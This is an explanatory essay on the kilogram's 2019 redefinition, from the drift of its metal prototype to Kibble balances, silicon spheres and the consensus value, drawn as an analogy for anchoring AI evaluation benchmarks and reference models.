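# From a single reference artefact to a reproducible specification: the kilogram's redefinition and the anchoring of AI evaluation standards

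## What does it mean to anchor a measurement?

From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder that the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) keeps at Sèvres, outside Paris. Similarly, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale the research group Epoch AI uses to rank AI models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is defined as exactly 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as exactly 150, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. These values were set rather than measured, so no test could show that GPT-5's score is really 149.

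An anchor is the thing whose value people fix by decision and use to determine the other values on a scale. If the anchor is one particular object, such as a cylinder, an AI model or a list of exam questions, it is an artefact standard. The alternative is a specification, a written definition and procedure from which other people can produce the standard without access to the original object. The kilogram went from artefact to specification in May 2019, after the mass of its cylinder, the International Prototype of the Kilogram (IPK), had drifted relative to its copies. AI evaluation still relies on particular models and fixed question lists, so the kilogram's redefinition is worth studying in some detail.

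### From a definition to a bag of apples

The kilogram is now defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, which links the energy of light to its frequency. In November 2018 the member states of the Metre Convention, the 1875 treaty behind the metric system, voted to set the constant at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. A joule second is a kilogram times a metre squared per second. The metre and the second were already defined through the speed of light and a frequency of the caesium atom, so fixing the Planck constant also fixes the size of the kilogram.

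Somebody still has to turn the number in the definition into an actual mass, a step called realisation. BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kilogram in the SI* (2021), the official guide to putting the definition into practice, describes realisation as establishing the value of a quantity, with its uncertainty, in a way that agrees with the definition. The definition does not prescribe an experiment for doing this. Two methods currently reach uncertainties of a few parts in a hundred million, or a few tens of micrograms on a kilogram. In one, a special balance sets the weight of an object against an electromagnetic force; in the other, scientists work out the number of atoms in a silicon sphere. The attraction of both methods is that they do not need another kilogram for comparison.

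Very few laboratories can do this, so everyone else depends on dissemination, the passing of the value from one standard to the next. About 60 countries hold platinum-iridium kilograms that began as copies of the IPK, as Davidson, Potgieter and Gabelaia (2026) explain in a guide for the UK's National Physical Laboratory. BIPM determines their values, for now from an agreed average of the realisations. The British copy, number 18, is the basis of every mass measurement in the country.

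*How Do You Know If Grocery Store Scales Are Accurate?*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the rest of the route in the American system, traced here backwards from the checkout. An inspector visits the shop with a set of field weights, usually of 1, 2 and 5 pounds, and places them on the scale. The state laboratory periodically compares those field weights with its working standards, the copies it uses for everyday calibration. It calibrates the working standards against reference weights that NIST supplied. The reference weights go back to NIST from time to time for comparison with the official kilogram.

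Each step down is coarser. Legal metrology sorts weights into classes. For weights of 100 grams and above, the best class, E1, has a tolerance of 0.5 parts per million, while class M3 has a tolerance of 0.05 per cent, according to Metric Views' *Is that really one kilogram?* (2024). On a one-kilogram weight, that is half a milligram compared with half a gram. The scale itself is less accurate still. Under the UK's *Non-automatic Weighing Instruments (EEC Requirements) Regulations 1995*, as originally made, a class III scale, the usual class for shops, could be off by half a scale interval for loads of up to 500 intervals. If the display moves in steps of 5 grams, a kilogram of apples may read 2.5 grams too high or too low. This hardly matters for apples, but NIST points out that for truffles at $1,000 a pound, an error of a hundredth of a pound costs the buyer or the seller $10.

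The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the field's international vocabulary, defines *metrological traceability* as a property of a measurement result that can be related to a reference through a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations", each of which contributes to the uncertainty. The reference may be a practical realisation of a unit's definition, a measurement procedure, or a measurement standard such as a metal weight. Whoever specifies the reference must also state when it was used, which matters if the reference later changes. JCGM notes that traceability does not ensure that the uncertainty is small enough for the purpose or that no mistakes were made. For example, a shop scale with fully documented calibrations is still too imprecise for measuring out a drug.

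How much uncertainty piles up along the way? The usual measure is the standard uncertainty, the estimated standard deviation attached to a measured value. If the errors at the different steps are independent, their standard uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Take some invented but plausible figures for one kilogram: 0.02 milligrams for the realisation, 0.2 for the laboratory's working standard, 50 for the field weight and 1,000 for the scale. The total is

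√(0.02² + 0.2² + 50² + 1,000²) ≈ 1,001 milligrams.

Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the scale. If the uncertainty of the realisation were a hundred times larger, the total would grow by about two thousandths of a milligram. This is why shoppers noticed nothing when the definition changed, and why only the few laboratories working at the top of a calibration chain may notice a fault there for decades. Whether an anchor is worth repairing depends on how much noise users further down the chain already tolerate.

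In this arithmetic, the anchor's own uncertainty is zero by convention. Until 2019 the IPK was exactly one kilogram. Immediately after the change it was still one kilogram, but with a relative uncertainty of one part in a hundred million, about 10 micrograms, and every mass value traced to the IPK took on the same extra uncertainty. The cylinder itself had not changed. The uncertainty had always existed in the relation between the cylinder and the constants of physics, but the old definition gave nobody a place to record it. Epoch AI's index likewise assigns no uncertainty to its two anchor models, and the interval around any other model's score describes that model's position relative to them.

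### Scores that decide something

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule for measuring AI models. The test set is the specific items used to score a model. When a benchmark reports the percentage of correct answers, the test set is the anchor, because 100 per cent means only that the model got all of these items right.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could help an amateur through difficult laboratory work. It writes 200 questions about experiments that have gone wrong and decides that any model answering at least 60 per cent correctly will get extra safeguards before release. The 60 per cent is a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which a developer or regulator requires different treatment. The new model answers 124 questions correctly, or 62 per cent, so it gets the safeguards. With five fewer correct answers, it would not have. If the 200 questions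 are a random draw from all those the developer might have asked, the standard uncertainty of the score is about 3.4 percentage points, so the score is well within one standard uncertainty of the threshold.

The developer could instead have required the safeguards for any model that does better than an older model that people already consider safe to release. The older model would then be a reference model, an AI model chosen as the point of comparison for scores, grades or safety judgements. If it answered 118 questions correctly, the new model's score of 124 would again trigger the safeguards. But the threshold would now depend on the older model as well as the questions, and anyone applying the rule next year would need access to both.

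Measurement matters in AI safety largely because of decisions like these. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) sets out research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It describes risk assessment as a way to determine whether a system crosses thresholds that demand specific action, and it lists metrology, the science of measurement, as a separate research area. It argues that a developer with imprecise measurements has to keep a large safety margin, which better measurements would let it reduce.

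Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo had already made a similar call in *Metrology for AI* (2019). They complained that researchers routinely compare two systems on a dataset without reporting whether it can resolve the difference between them, which nobody would do when reporting a length. Their example was WS353, a set of 353 word pairs that between 13 and 16 people had rated for similarity on a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers score a program by how closely its ranking of the pairs follows the average human rating. Welty and colleagues liken those ratings to the original metre rod and insist that changing the instructions to the raters creates a new instrument.

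Others have since used the same name for different proposals. In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) call for a separate profession of "model metrology", because the people who build the models now also build the tests, much as early astronomers ground their own lenses. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) calls for a formal theory that would settle, among other things, when a number properly represents an ordering of AI systems by capability. These proposals do not fit together neatly. Error bars on a fixed dataset would largely satisfy Welty and colleagues, whereas Saxon and colleagues would rather replace fixed datasets, which models can memorise, with freshly generated test cases.

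### Three things called drift

That disagreement is partly about what goes wrong with an anchor over time. People use "drift" to mean three different problems, and fixing one may not help with the others.

Anchor drift is a change in the anchor itself. Morley and Trumpfheller (2024), in *Metrology in Short*, imagine that a 10-gram piece breaks off the object that defines the kilogram. The remaining object would be 990 grams by the old standard but still exactly one kilogram by definition, so the measured mass of everything else would rise by about one per cent. A bag of flour that balanced the object before the break would now measure roughly 1,010 grams. Dirt and careless cleaning also alter the object, on a smaller scale. In AI evaluation, the equivalent would be a company altering the model behind an unchanged name, or the maintainers of a test set correcting some of its answers without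 changing its version number.

Copy drift happens when the anchor stays the same but the working copies diverge from it. The inspector's field weights pick up moisture or wear away, so the state laboratory keeps checking them. Two AI laboratories' versions of the same benchmark could diverge in a similar way if one laboratory kept an old copy of the questions or reworded the instructions to the model. Copy drift is the easiest of these problems to fix, provided the anchor is still available, because a laboratory can compare the copy with the anchor and correct the difference.

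Meaning drift occurs when an anchor stays the same but what it stands for changes. Mass offers no good example, because a cylinder that never changed would stand for the same amount of matter in any century. Money is a better comparison. A tax exemption for incomes below $10,000 can stay in the statute book unchanged for forty years while the people it covers become fewer and poorer. Similarly, an AI test set can remain identical while its answers enter the training data of new models (contamination), so that a correct answer that once took some working out may now take only recall. Or the best models may all come to score so near the top that the test no longer tells them apart (saturation), which Saxon and colleagues consider inevitable for popular static benchmarks. A regulator might also choose a reference model because it is the most capable system on the market, preserve the file perfectly,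 and find two years later that its capabilities are ordinary. Better storage or recalibration would not have helped, because somebody has to decide again what the anchor is for.

Anchor drift and copy drift are very hard to tell apart in a laboratory. If a copy and its anchor once balanced and now differ by 50 micrograms, the balance shows the difference but not which of the two changed. If a dozen copies all shifted the same way relative to the anchor, the anchor would be suspect, though the copies might instead have aged alike. Under the old definition, any such shift was formally a change in the copies, because the IPK's mass was fixed at one kilogram. BIPM still stores the IPK and its six official copies under the same conditions as before 2019, partly because scientists can now track the IPK's mass against realisations of the new definition and may find out how stable it is.

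## How did the kilogram's metal standard drift?

The IPK is a cylinder of 90 per cent platinum and 10 per cent iridium, about 39 millimetres tall and 39 across. The London firm Johnson Matthey supplied the metal for it and two other cylinders. In 1880 scientists at the Paris Observatory compared all three with the Kilogramme des Archives, the platinum kilogram that France had made at the end of the eighteenth century, and chose the one whose mass matched. Davis (2003), in *The SI unit of mass*, notes the irony that the old kilogram later turned out to be losing mass. It lost about 0.43 milligrams in the 58 years to 1939, and nobody knows how much it had lost before 1880.

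### Who could use which cylinder

Johnson Matthey then supplied metal for forty more cylinders, which their makers adjusted to within 1 milligram of the IPK. In 1889 about 30 of them went by lot to the member countries of the Metre Convention as national prototypes. BIPM stored the IPK in a vault with two official copies, a number that later grew to six. Opening the vault takes three keys, held separately by the director of BIPM, the French national archives, and the president of the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which supervises BIPM.

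For calibrations, BIPM used separate working standards of the same alloy, two in 1889 and ten by 2014. Under the rules described in *Recalibration of the U.S. National Prototype Kilogram* (Davis, 1985), only the CIPM could permit the use of the IPK or an official copy. The director could authorise the use of number 25, a cylinder reserved for exceptional occasions, and staff used numbers 9 and 31 for routine work. So when BIPM recalibrated the American national kilogram in 1984, it relied on a 1983 comparison of 9 and 31 with number 25, a 1965 comparison of number 25 with two official copies, and the last weighing that involved the IPK, a comparison with the official copies made 38 years earlier, in 1946.

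To protect the IPK from scratches and dirt, BIPM used it very rarely. *The procedure for cleaning and washing platinum-iridium kilogram prototypes* (Girard, 1990) lists every use up to then: 1888, 1939, 1946 and 1988–89.

### Fifty micrograms in a century

BIPM first checked the national prototypes between 1899 and 1911. It compared 25 cylinders with the average of a group that agreed well among themselves, without using the IPK. One cylinder had been seriously damaged, and only two of the others had changed by as much as 50 micrograms. In a history of BIPM's first 50 years, Charles Guillaume extrapolated from the results so far that the kilogram would be stable to one part in a hundred million for 10,000 years.

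The first doubts about the IPK came in 1939, when BIPM compared it with its six official copies and someone suggested that it had lost tens of micrograms since 1889. While war interrupted the work, BIPM developed a standard way of cleaning the cylinders, by rubbing them with a chamois leather soaked in solvent and then washing them with steam. It cleaned all seven and compared them again in 1946, but did not measure how much mass the cleaning had removed. The loss now looked less certain. In the second verification of the national prototypes, which BIPM finished in 1954, four of the 1889 cylinders seemed to have gained more than 30 micrograms for no apparent reason.

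By the third verification, from 1988 to 1992, BIPM had balances with a standard deviation of about 1 microgram, compared with roughly 6 for a single weighing in the 1880s. It compared the six official copies and prototype number 25 with the IPK. Six of these seven cylinders had become heavier relative to the IPK since their first calibration, most by about 50 micrograms in a hundred years. 22 of the 27 other prototypes tested had also become heavier relative to the IPK.

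Fifty micrograms is 50 parts in a billion of a kilogram. It is about a thousandth of the mass of a drop of water, and a tenth of the tolerance for the best class of commercial one-kilogram weights. If the IPK had lost 50 micrograms evenly from its surface, the missing layer would have been roughly one atom thick.

### Which cylinder moved?

A balance of this kind measures differences in mass. If BIPM compares every pair in a set of six cylinders, it gets 15 differences, of which only five are independent. If all six cylinders were 10 micrograms heavier, every difference would stay the same, so calculating their masses requires an assumption from outside the weighings. In the first verification, the assumption was that the average mass of the cylinders that appeared stable relative to one another had not changed. Later, it was that the IPK had a mass of one kilogram.

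The old definition made the kilogram equal to the mass of the IPK, so the divergence between the IPK and its copies could only be recorded as a gain in the copies' mass. Because dirt adds mass to a cylinder, the CIPM ruled at the time of the third verification that the definition referred to the IPK just after cleaning and washing by BIPM's method. Between washings, the IPK therefore weighed slightly more than a kilogram.

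Although the IPK seems to be the one that changed, its copies could have aged alike, because they were made of the same alloy, cleaned the same way and, in the case of the official copies, kept in the same safe. Davis adds in his 2003 review that the IPK and all its copies might be drifting together relative to the constants of physics, which comparing them with one another could not reveal. The evidence available then had not shown such a drift, but settling the matter required an independent way to measure a kilogram.

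### The suspects

Dirt is the best-documented cause of change. A platinum-iridium cylinder typically gains about a microgram a year from the air, and more in the first months after a wash. Number 31, which was scratched, picked up pollutants faster than number 9. However, BIPM washed every cylinder in the third verification, so ordinary dirt could explain the 50 micrograms only if some of it survived the washing. Mercury might survive it. In 2013 researchers at Newcastle University reported mercury at the surface of all six nineteenth-century platinum weights they examined, and the IPK had stood within centimetres of a mercury thermometer since at least the late 1980s. This makes mercury contamination plausible but does not show that the IPK and its copies took up different amounts.

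Cleaning was a possible cause of the drift, because rubbing might remove metal along with the dirt. Tests provide evidence against this, because the loss of mass becomes negligible after two washes, whereas a method that removed metal would keep removing it. When BIPM washed two official copies a third time in 2014, their masses changed by less than half a microgram. The effect of earlier cleanings is harder to determine because measurements from 1946 are missing.

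Outgassing, the slow escape of gas trapped in the metal, would make a cylinder lighter even if nobody touched it. The IPK came from an earlier batch of alloy than the national prototypes, and BIPM first stored it under a partial vacuum, so it could conceivably have outgassed differently, but little else supports this explanation. Davis wrote in 2003 that nobody had proposed a plausible mechanism for a steady loss of mass by the IPK or a steady gain by the copies.

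### The IPK comes out again

Popular accounts of the kilogram tend to stop at the 1989 check of the national standards. *Kilogram celebrates 125th birthday*, published in September 2014, describes that check as the last and gives about 50 micrograms as the largest deviation. By then BIPM had already taken the IPK out of its safe again. To keep the unit the same size under the new definition, the laboratories preparing it needed to know the Planck constant in terms of the existing kilogram, so they had to link their measurements to the IPK again.

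In February 2014 the BIPM washed the IPK twice. The first wash removed 14.7 micrograms and the second 2.1, a total of 16.8 micrograms after 22 years in storage. The six official copies lost between 13 and 17 micrograms each, so all seven had collected dirt at about the same rate.

On average, the copies had lost 1 microgram relative to the IPK since the third verification, with a standard deviation of 3 micrograms. If the old trend had continued, they would have gained roughly another 10 micrograms. BIPM also borrowed number 34, which had sat unused at the French Academy of Sciences since the third verification. After washing, its mass was within 1 microgram of its earlier value. Stock (2015), in *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition*, concluded that the campaign did not confirm the long-term drift.

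| Cylinders | Change relative to the IPK since the third verification |
|---|---|
| Six official copies | −6 to +3 µg, average −1 µg |
| Number 34, French Academy of Sciences | −1 µg |
| BIPM's ten working standards | −18 to −88 µg |

The 50-microgram gap had stopped growing but had not closed, and there are at least two possible explanations. The cylinders may have drifted apart early on and then become stable, or the apparent trend may have come partly from errors in the older measurements. That trend rested on at most three data points for each official copy, and according to Davis, only the 1989 points had an uncertainty that was easy to assess. Twenty-two years of stability is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and the results would not have shown a drift common to all seven cylinders.

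### The error that reached users

Surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that all ten working standards had lost mass. BIPM had been using them to calibrate everyone else's kilograms. If a working standard is 35 micrograms lighter than its recorded value, any object that balances it is assigned that recorded value and so appears 35 micrograms heavier than it is. BIPM found an offset of this size in the mass unit it had been passing on.

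BIPM compared the working standards with one another and saw them spread apart by about 70 micrograms, but nobody noticed that they were all losing mass. To convert the differences into masses, BIPM assumed that the standards that looked most stable had not changed. According to the CIPM's *Proceedings of Session I of the 104th meeting* (2015), Michael Stock of BIPM explained to the CIPM that these standards had also lost mass, and that the shared loss could not be detected without the IPK. A majority vote among the cylinders would have given the wrong answer because they had all drifted in the same direction.

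The stated standard uncertainty of the working unit had been 7 micrograms, a fifth of the actual error. Carl Williams of NIST called this mismatch the biggest issue when the Consultative Committee for Mass and Related Quantities (CCM), which advises the CIPM, discussed the results. The CCM's *Report of the 15th meeting* (2015) also records that Lars Nielsen of the Danish metrology institute first identified a possible problem with the scale, in work still unpublished at the time.

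Wear is the likely cause, since the standards that BIPM had weighed most often had lost the most mass. Estefanía de Mirandés of BIPM fitted several models to 546 comparisons made between 1992 and 2013. In the best fit, one balance began wearing the standards in 2004, the year BIPM modified it. The losses nearly stopped in 2010, when that balance went out of service. This explanation was still a hypothesis in 2015, because the balance was in pieces and nobody could test it. De Mirandés estimated the uncertainty from the choice of model at 17 micrograms, which BIPM did not include in the 3-microgram uncertainty it gave for its corrected values. The choice of model affects the corrections for particular years but not the 35 micrograms, which BIPM measured directly against the IPK.

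National institutes could not have found the error by checking with each other either, because they had all taken their unit from BIPM. In a July 2014 report on a key comparison, in which institutes independently measure comparable standards, CCM (2014) correctly took their good agreement as evidence that mass measurement was uniform around the world.

This affected national standards further down the chain, including those of the United States. In 2010 BIPM recalibrated the US national kilogram, number 20, and found it 45 micrograms heavier than in 1999. Its companion, number 4, had gained 53 micrograms by 2011. *The Dissemination of Mass in the United States* (Kubarych and Abbott, 2014) called such changes unprecedented over so short an interval. NIST had not detected them itself because its cylinders had apparently all changed together. It advised laboratories working at the highest accuracy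 to have their reference weights recalibrated, and in 2011 it shifted its own mass scale to match BIPM's. *A summary of the Planck constant measurements using a watt balance* (2015) acknowledges that the scale NIST had adopted differed from that of the IPK.

PTB's *Information on the correction of measurement values of national prototypes*, a notice from the German metrology institute to its customers, gives corrections for BIPM's error that grow roughly linearly from 4 micrograms for calibrations in 2003 to 35 for those in 2013. That implies an error of about 26 micrograms for 2010, more than half of number 20's apparent gain. Some of the rest was probably dirt, since nobody had cleaned the cylinder before weighing it.

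By 2014, the error reaching users came from the BIPM's working copies, not the IPK itself. Drift in the copies is supposed to be easy to fix, and the BIPM was able to correct its certificates back to 2003 once it had compared the copies with the IPK. But because the IPK was used sparingly to protect it from wear, the copies had gone unchecked for 22 years. Few users would have noticed the error. CCM (2015), which recommended how institutes should handle the corrections, noted that the institutes' own uncertainties for one-kilogram calibrations ranged from 28 to 1,850 micrograms.

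When CIPM members asked how to catch such a problem earlier next time, Stock answered that the best solution would be working experiments that realise the kilogram independently of any artefact. Until those were ready, BIPM sorted its working standards by how often it used them (Stock, 2021, *Overview of mass calibration work and maintenance of BIPM working standards*). It uses six for everyday calibrations, four to ten times a year. It compares these annually with three that it otherwise leaves alone, and every five years with three more that it washes first. In the first five-year check, washing removed 9 micrograms. BIPM inferred that its everyday standards had been gaining about 1.8 micrograms of dirt a year, and it sent its customers the corrections in February 2021.

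## Can anyone now reproduce a kilogram?

Several laboratories now run the kind of experiments Stock asked for. According to BIPM, "any laboratory, or collaboration of laboratories, with the means to do so" can realise the 2019 definition.

The definition fixes the Planck constant, h, at 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. Multiplying h by a frequency gives an energy, and dividing that energy by the square of the speed of light gives a mass. A particle of light with the energy equivalent of one kilogram would have a frequency of about 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ hertz. Nobody can make such light, so laboratories use one of two less direct methods.

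### Weighing with electricity

Bryan Kibble of the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) invented the first method in 1975. In his instrument, now known as the Kibble balance, a coil of wire hangs in a strong magnetic field from one arm of a balance. The laboratory takes measurements in two modes.

In weighing mode, a mass m rests on the balance and pulls down with a force mg, where g is the local acceleration due to gravity. The laboratory passes a current I through the coil and adjusts it until the magnetic force holds the mass still. For a wire of length L in a field of strength B,

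mg = BLI.

This would be enough to calculate m if anyone could measure B and L accurately enough. Since nobody can, the balance has a moving mode. The laboratory takes the mass off, switches off the current and moves the coil through the same field at a vertical speed v. The motion produces a voltage V₂ across the coil:

V₂ = BLv.

If BL is the same in both modes, dividing one equation by the other eliminates it and leaves

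mgv = IV₂.

The left side is mechanical power and the right side is electrical power. For a one-kilogram mass and a speed of 2 millimetres a second, each is about 20 milliwatts. The balance never converts one into the other, because the coil carries current only while it is still. *The watt or Kibble balance* (Robinson and Schlamminger, 2016) explains that friction and electrical resistance therefore don't spoil the comparison, as they would if the instrument worked like a motor.

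The Planck constant comes in through the electrical measurements. When microwaves of frequency f shine on a junction between two superconductors, the Josephson effect produces a voltage across the junction in exact steps of hf/(2e), where e is the charge of an electron. The laboratory matches the coil's voltage against n₂ such steps at frequency f₂, so V₂ = n₂f₂h/(2e). To measure the current in weighing mode, it passes the current through a resistor R and matches the resulting voltage in the same way, which gives V₁ = n₁f₁h/(2e).

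The resistance comes from the quantum Hall effect. Some very thin conductors, when cold and in a strong magnetic field, have a resistance of exactly h/(ie²), where i is a whole number. If R has this value, the current is

I = V₁/R = n₁f₁h/(2e) × ie²/h = n₁if₁e/2.

Multiplying by V₂ makes the electron's charge cancel out, so that IV₂ = n₁n₂if₁f₂h/4. Substituting this into the power equation gives

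m = n₁n₂i f₁f₂h/(4gv).

On the right-hand side, n₁, n₂ and i are whole numbers, and f₁ and f₂ are the microwave frequencies in the weighing and moving modes. Measuring g and v requires only the metre and the second, so h is the only quantity on that side whose unit includes the kilogram.

In practice, existing balances use an ordinary resistor, which the laboratory calibrates separately against a quantum Hall device. The coil also tends to sway and tilt as it moves. In some designs, any sideways force multiplied by sideways speed adds an error to the power, and the laboratory has to either align the balance until the error is below about one part in a billion or correct for it. China's "joule balance" is a variant of the same idea.

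### Counting atoms

The second method uses a silicon sphere about 94 millimetres across. Its makers enrich the silicon in one isotope, silicon-28, and grow it as a single crystal, in which the atoms form a regular pattern of tiny cubes with eight atoms to each cube. Scientists measure the edge of a cube, a, with X-rays and the diameter of the sphere with laser light. If the sphere's volume is V, the number of atoms in it is

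N = 8V/a³.

The edge is about 0.54 nanometres, so N is roughly 2 × 10²⁵. The mass of the sphere is N times the mass of one silicon atom. Physicists know the ratio of that atom's mass to the Planck constant, h, very accurately from other experiments, so fixing h fixes the mass of the atom and therefore the mass of the sphere.

Because the volume depends on the cube of the diameter, a laboratory that needs the volume to within 2 parts in 100 million must measure the average diameter to within about 0.6 nanometres, slightly more than the width of one of the crystal's cubes. It must also correct for traces of other silicon isotopes, for defects in the crystal, and for the thin layer of oxide and dirt on the surface. The isotopes and the crystal spacing should not change with time, so for later realisations the laboratory only has to remeasure the volume and the surface, which BIPM estimates would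 take a few weeks.

Having both methods is useful because they have little in common. An error in measuring local gravity would affect the Kibble balance but not the sphere, while an error in measuring the oxide's thickness would affect only the sphere. BIPM's working standards, by contrast, had drifted together by 35 micrograms, partly because they were similar objects handled in similar ways. Results from the two methods could still agree by luck or share an error in measuring length, but they are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction for the same reason.

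Results from the same method are less independent. Japan's sphere and one of the two that PTB uses came from the same international project, and Japan's institute still relies on that project's values for the crystal spacing and the atomic mass. An error in those values could therefore affect more than one country's result, though the Kibble balances would help to reveal it.

### Fixing the number before the experiments agreed

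The two methods disagreed for years. In early 2005 the gap was nearly one part in a million, or a milligram on a kilogram, according to NIST's *Replace Kilogram Artifact Now With Definition Based on Nature, Experts Say* (2005). That was about twenty times the divergence between the IPK and its copies. Five metrologists still proposed redefining the kilogram immediately and keeping the cylinder as a working reference for now. They argued that the gains for electrical measurement and fundamental physics outweighed a little extra uncertainty in mass.

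The official bodies waited. CCM (2013) recommended four conditions for going ahead:

- At least three independent experiments, including both methods, should give consistent values of the Planck constant, each with a standard uncertainty of no more than 5 parts in 100 million.
- At least one of them should reach 2 parts in 100 million.
- BIPM's standards and the masses used in the experiments should have been compared as directly as possible with the IPK.
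- The procedures for realising the new kilogram and passing it on should have been validated.

Four years later, CCM (2017) declared the conditions met. But its restatement of the first condition omitted the word "consistent", and the same document acknowledged that the most precise recent results failed the standard statistical test of consistency. Stock and Davidson recall in their *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* (2026) that the eight results for the Planck constant differed by as much as four standard uncertainties. If laboratories had used those experiments to make kilograms, the kilograms would have differed by up to 70 micrograms.

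The committee went ahead since it expected the combined value to be good enough for even the most demanding uses. That seems reasonable, because 70 micrograms is about a seventh of the tolerance on the best class of commercial one-kilogram weights. But the redefinition came before laboratories could reproduce the kilogram interchangeably.

The number chosen for h kept the kilogram the same size. Before 2019, laboratories put a mass that the 2014 weighings had linked to the IPK on a Kibble balance and solved the balance equation for h instead of m. A task group of the Committee on Data for Science and Technology (CODATA), which recommends values for the constants of physics, then combined the results. Because m is proportional to h in the equation, a number larger by one part in a million would have raised the value of every mass by the same proportion, adding a milligram to the value of a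 one-kilogram weight.

The task group's calculation initially gave an uncertainty of 6 parts in a billion. According to minutes on the BIPM website, the data were "somewhat inconsistent", and the group widened the figure to 10 parts in a billion to reduce the disagreements to an acceptable level. This is why the IPK acquired an uncertainty of 10 micrograms in May 2019.

### Three rounds of comparison

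BIPM has since organised three key comparisons of the experiments, labelled 2019, 2021 and 2024. Each institute uses its own experiment to determine the mass of one or two 1 kg standards, then sends them to BIPM, which compares them with one another and with its platinum-iridium working standards. *Realization of the kilogram* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which BIPM measured 468 differences in mass between pairs of standards. For most of the standards, these weighings added only about 1.5 micrograms of uncertainty, far less than the experiments did.

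BIPM then averages the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. It expresses this reference value as a difference from its own mass unit, which it still derives from the IPK. The reference values were −18.8 micrograms in 2019, −15.2 in 2021 and −10.7 in 2024. In the 2024 round, a cylinder of exactly one kilogram on the IPK's scale came out on average 10.7 micrograms lighter when the institutes measured it from the Planck constant. That difference is smaller than its standard uncertainty of 13.6 micrograms, so it is not evidence that the two scales differ.

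These results also cannot yet show whether the IPK is drifting. A loss of 50 micrograms per century would be 2.5 micrograms in five years, while each reference value has an uncertainty of 6 to 8 micrograms.

A good way to see how well the experiments agree is to compare Germany's PTB, which uses silicon spheres, with the National Research Council of Canada (NRC), which uses a Kibble balance. They reported the smallest uncertainties in the first two rounds. In 2019, PTB's result was 39.9 micrograms below the BIPM unit, with an uncertainty of 12.8, and NRC's was 3.4 below, with an uncertainty of 11.8. The gap was 36.5 micrograms. If their errors are independent, its uncertainty is

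√(12.8² + 11.8²) ≈ 17.4 micrograms,

and the gap is 36.5/17.4 ≈ 2.1 times as large. The same calculation for each round gives:

| Round | PTB (µg) | NRC (µg) | Gap (µg) | Combined uncertainty (µg) | Gap ÷ uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | −39.9 | −3.4 | 36.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| 2021 | −46.3 | +3.8 | 50.1 | 18.1 | 2.8 |
| 2024 | −18.5 | +9.5 | 28.0 | 18.1 | 1.5 |

If both institutes had estimated their uncertainties correctly, a gap as large as the one in 2021 would occur by chance about once in 200 comparisons. A gap as large as the one in 2024 would occur about once in eight, which is unremarkable.

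Part of the improvement came from PTB finding a mistake. It uses X-rays to measure the oxygen on the surface of its spheres, and its analysis had overestimated the background signal and so underestimated the oxygen. Correcting this raised the calculated mass of the surface layers by about 14 micrograms, and a related correction to the volume added one more. PTB concluded that its results in the first two rounds contained a similar error. If the same 15 micrograms applied in 2021, the gap with Canada would have been about 35 micrograms, or 1.9 times the combined uncertainty. The correction therefore explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it.

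The comparisons had other problems. PTB sent two standards to each round, and their results have differed by 14 to 24 micrograms every time. PTB looked for the cause in 2023 and 2024 but reached no clear conclusion. In the 2024 round, the results for China's two standards differed by 195 micrograms. Neither BIPM nor the Chinese institute could explain the difference, and they agreed to withdraw one of the standards. Canada's quantum Hall equipment was broken during one of its two measurement runs, so NRC estimated the resistance from the past behaviour of its resistors and repeated the experiment after repairing the equipment.

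The 2024 results passed the consistency test as a group. The test divides each result's distance from the reference value by that result's uncertainty, squares these ratios and adds them up. The total was 5.5, well below the limit of 16.9. The 2019 results had also passed, even though the two most precise ones disagreed. A test of the whole group can miss this kind of disagreement because many of the other results have uncertainties of 30 micrograms or more, which makes them consistent with a wide range of values.

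### A kilogram by consensus

If each institute passed on its own kilogram, a weight calibrated in Germany and one calibrated in Canada could carry slightly incompatible certificates. The CCM therefore asked institutes with their own experiments to use a common value until the results agree to within their stated uncertainties. CCM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025) describes this consensus value as effectively the world's best estimate of the kilogram. In practice, it is a correction to the mass unit that BIPM maintains with its metal cylinders:

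| In force from | Mass assigned to the IPK | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2019 | 1 kg | 10 µg |
| 1 February 2021 | 1 kg − 2 µg | 20 µg |
| 1 March 2023 | 1 kg − 7 µg | 20 µg |
| 1 March 2026 | 1 kg − 12 µg | 20 µg |

The correction is normally the plain average of the last three reference values. When the CCM calculated the first correction, only one key comparison had taken place, which gave −19 micrograms, so it added two earlier results. These were the 2014 weighings against the IPK, which count as zero, and a 2016 trial comparison of the experiments, which gave +12 micrograms. The average of the three is about −2 micrograms (Stock, Davidson and Fang, 2022, *Dissemination of the kilogram following its redefinition*).

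In 2026 the average was −14.9 micrograms, 7.9 micrograms below the previous correction. The CCM's rules allow it to limit each change to 5 micrograms, so that the world's mass scale does not jump whenever a laboratory improves its experiment or a new laboratory joins. The CCM applied the limit and set the correction at −12 micrograms.

The average also reacts slowly. Since 2019 the reference values have moved closer to the BIPM unit, from −18.8 to −10.7, while the official correction has moved away from it, from −2 to −12, because the early results of 0 and +12 dropped out of the average. If the next comparison gives −10.7 again, the average will be about −12.2 and the correction will hardly need to change. The limit has left the 2026 correction closer to the latest measurements than the full average would have been.

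The uncertainty doubled to 20 micrograms when the kilogram moved from the IPK to the new experiments. The CCM chose this figure instead of calculating it from the data. The calculated uncertainty of the 2026 average is only 4.7 micrograms. The larger figure reflects what a well-established experiment can typically achieve by itself, and it is wide enough to cover the disagreement between the best experiments. It also prepares users for the uncertainties they can expect when institutes eventually rely on their own experiments.

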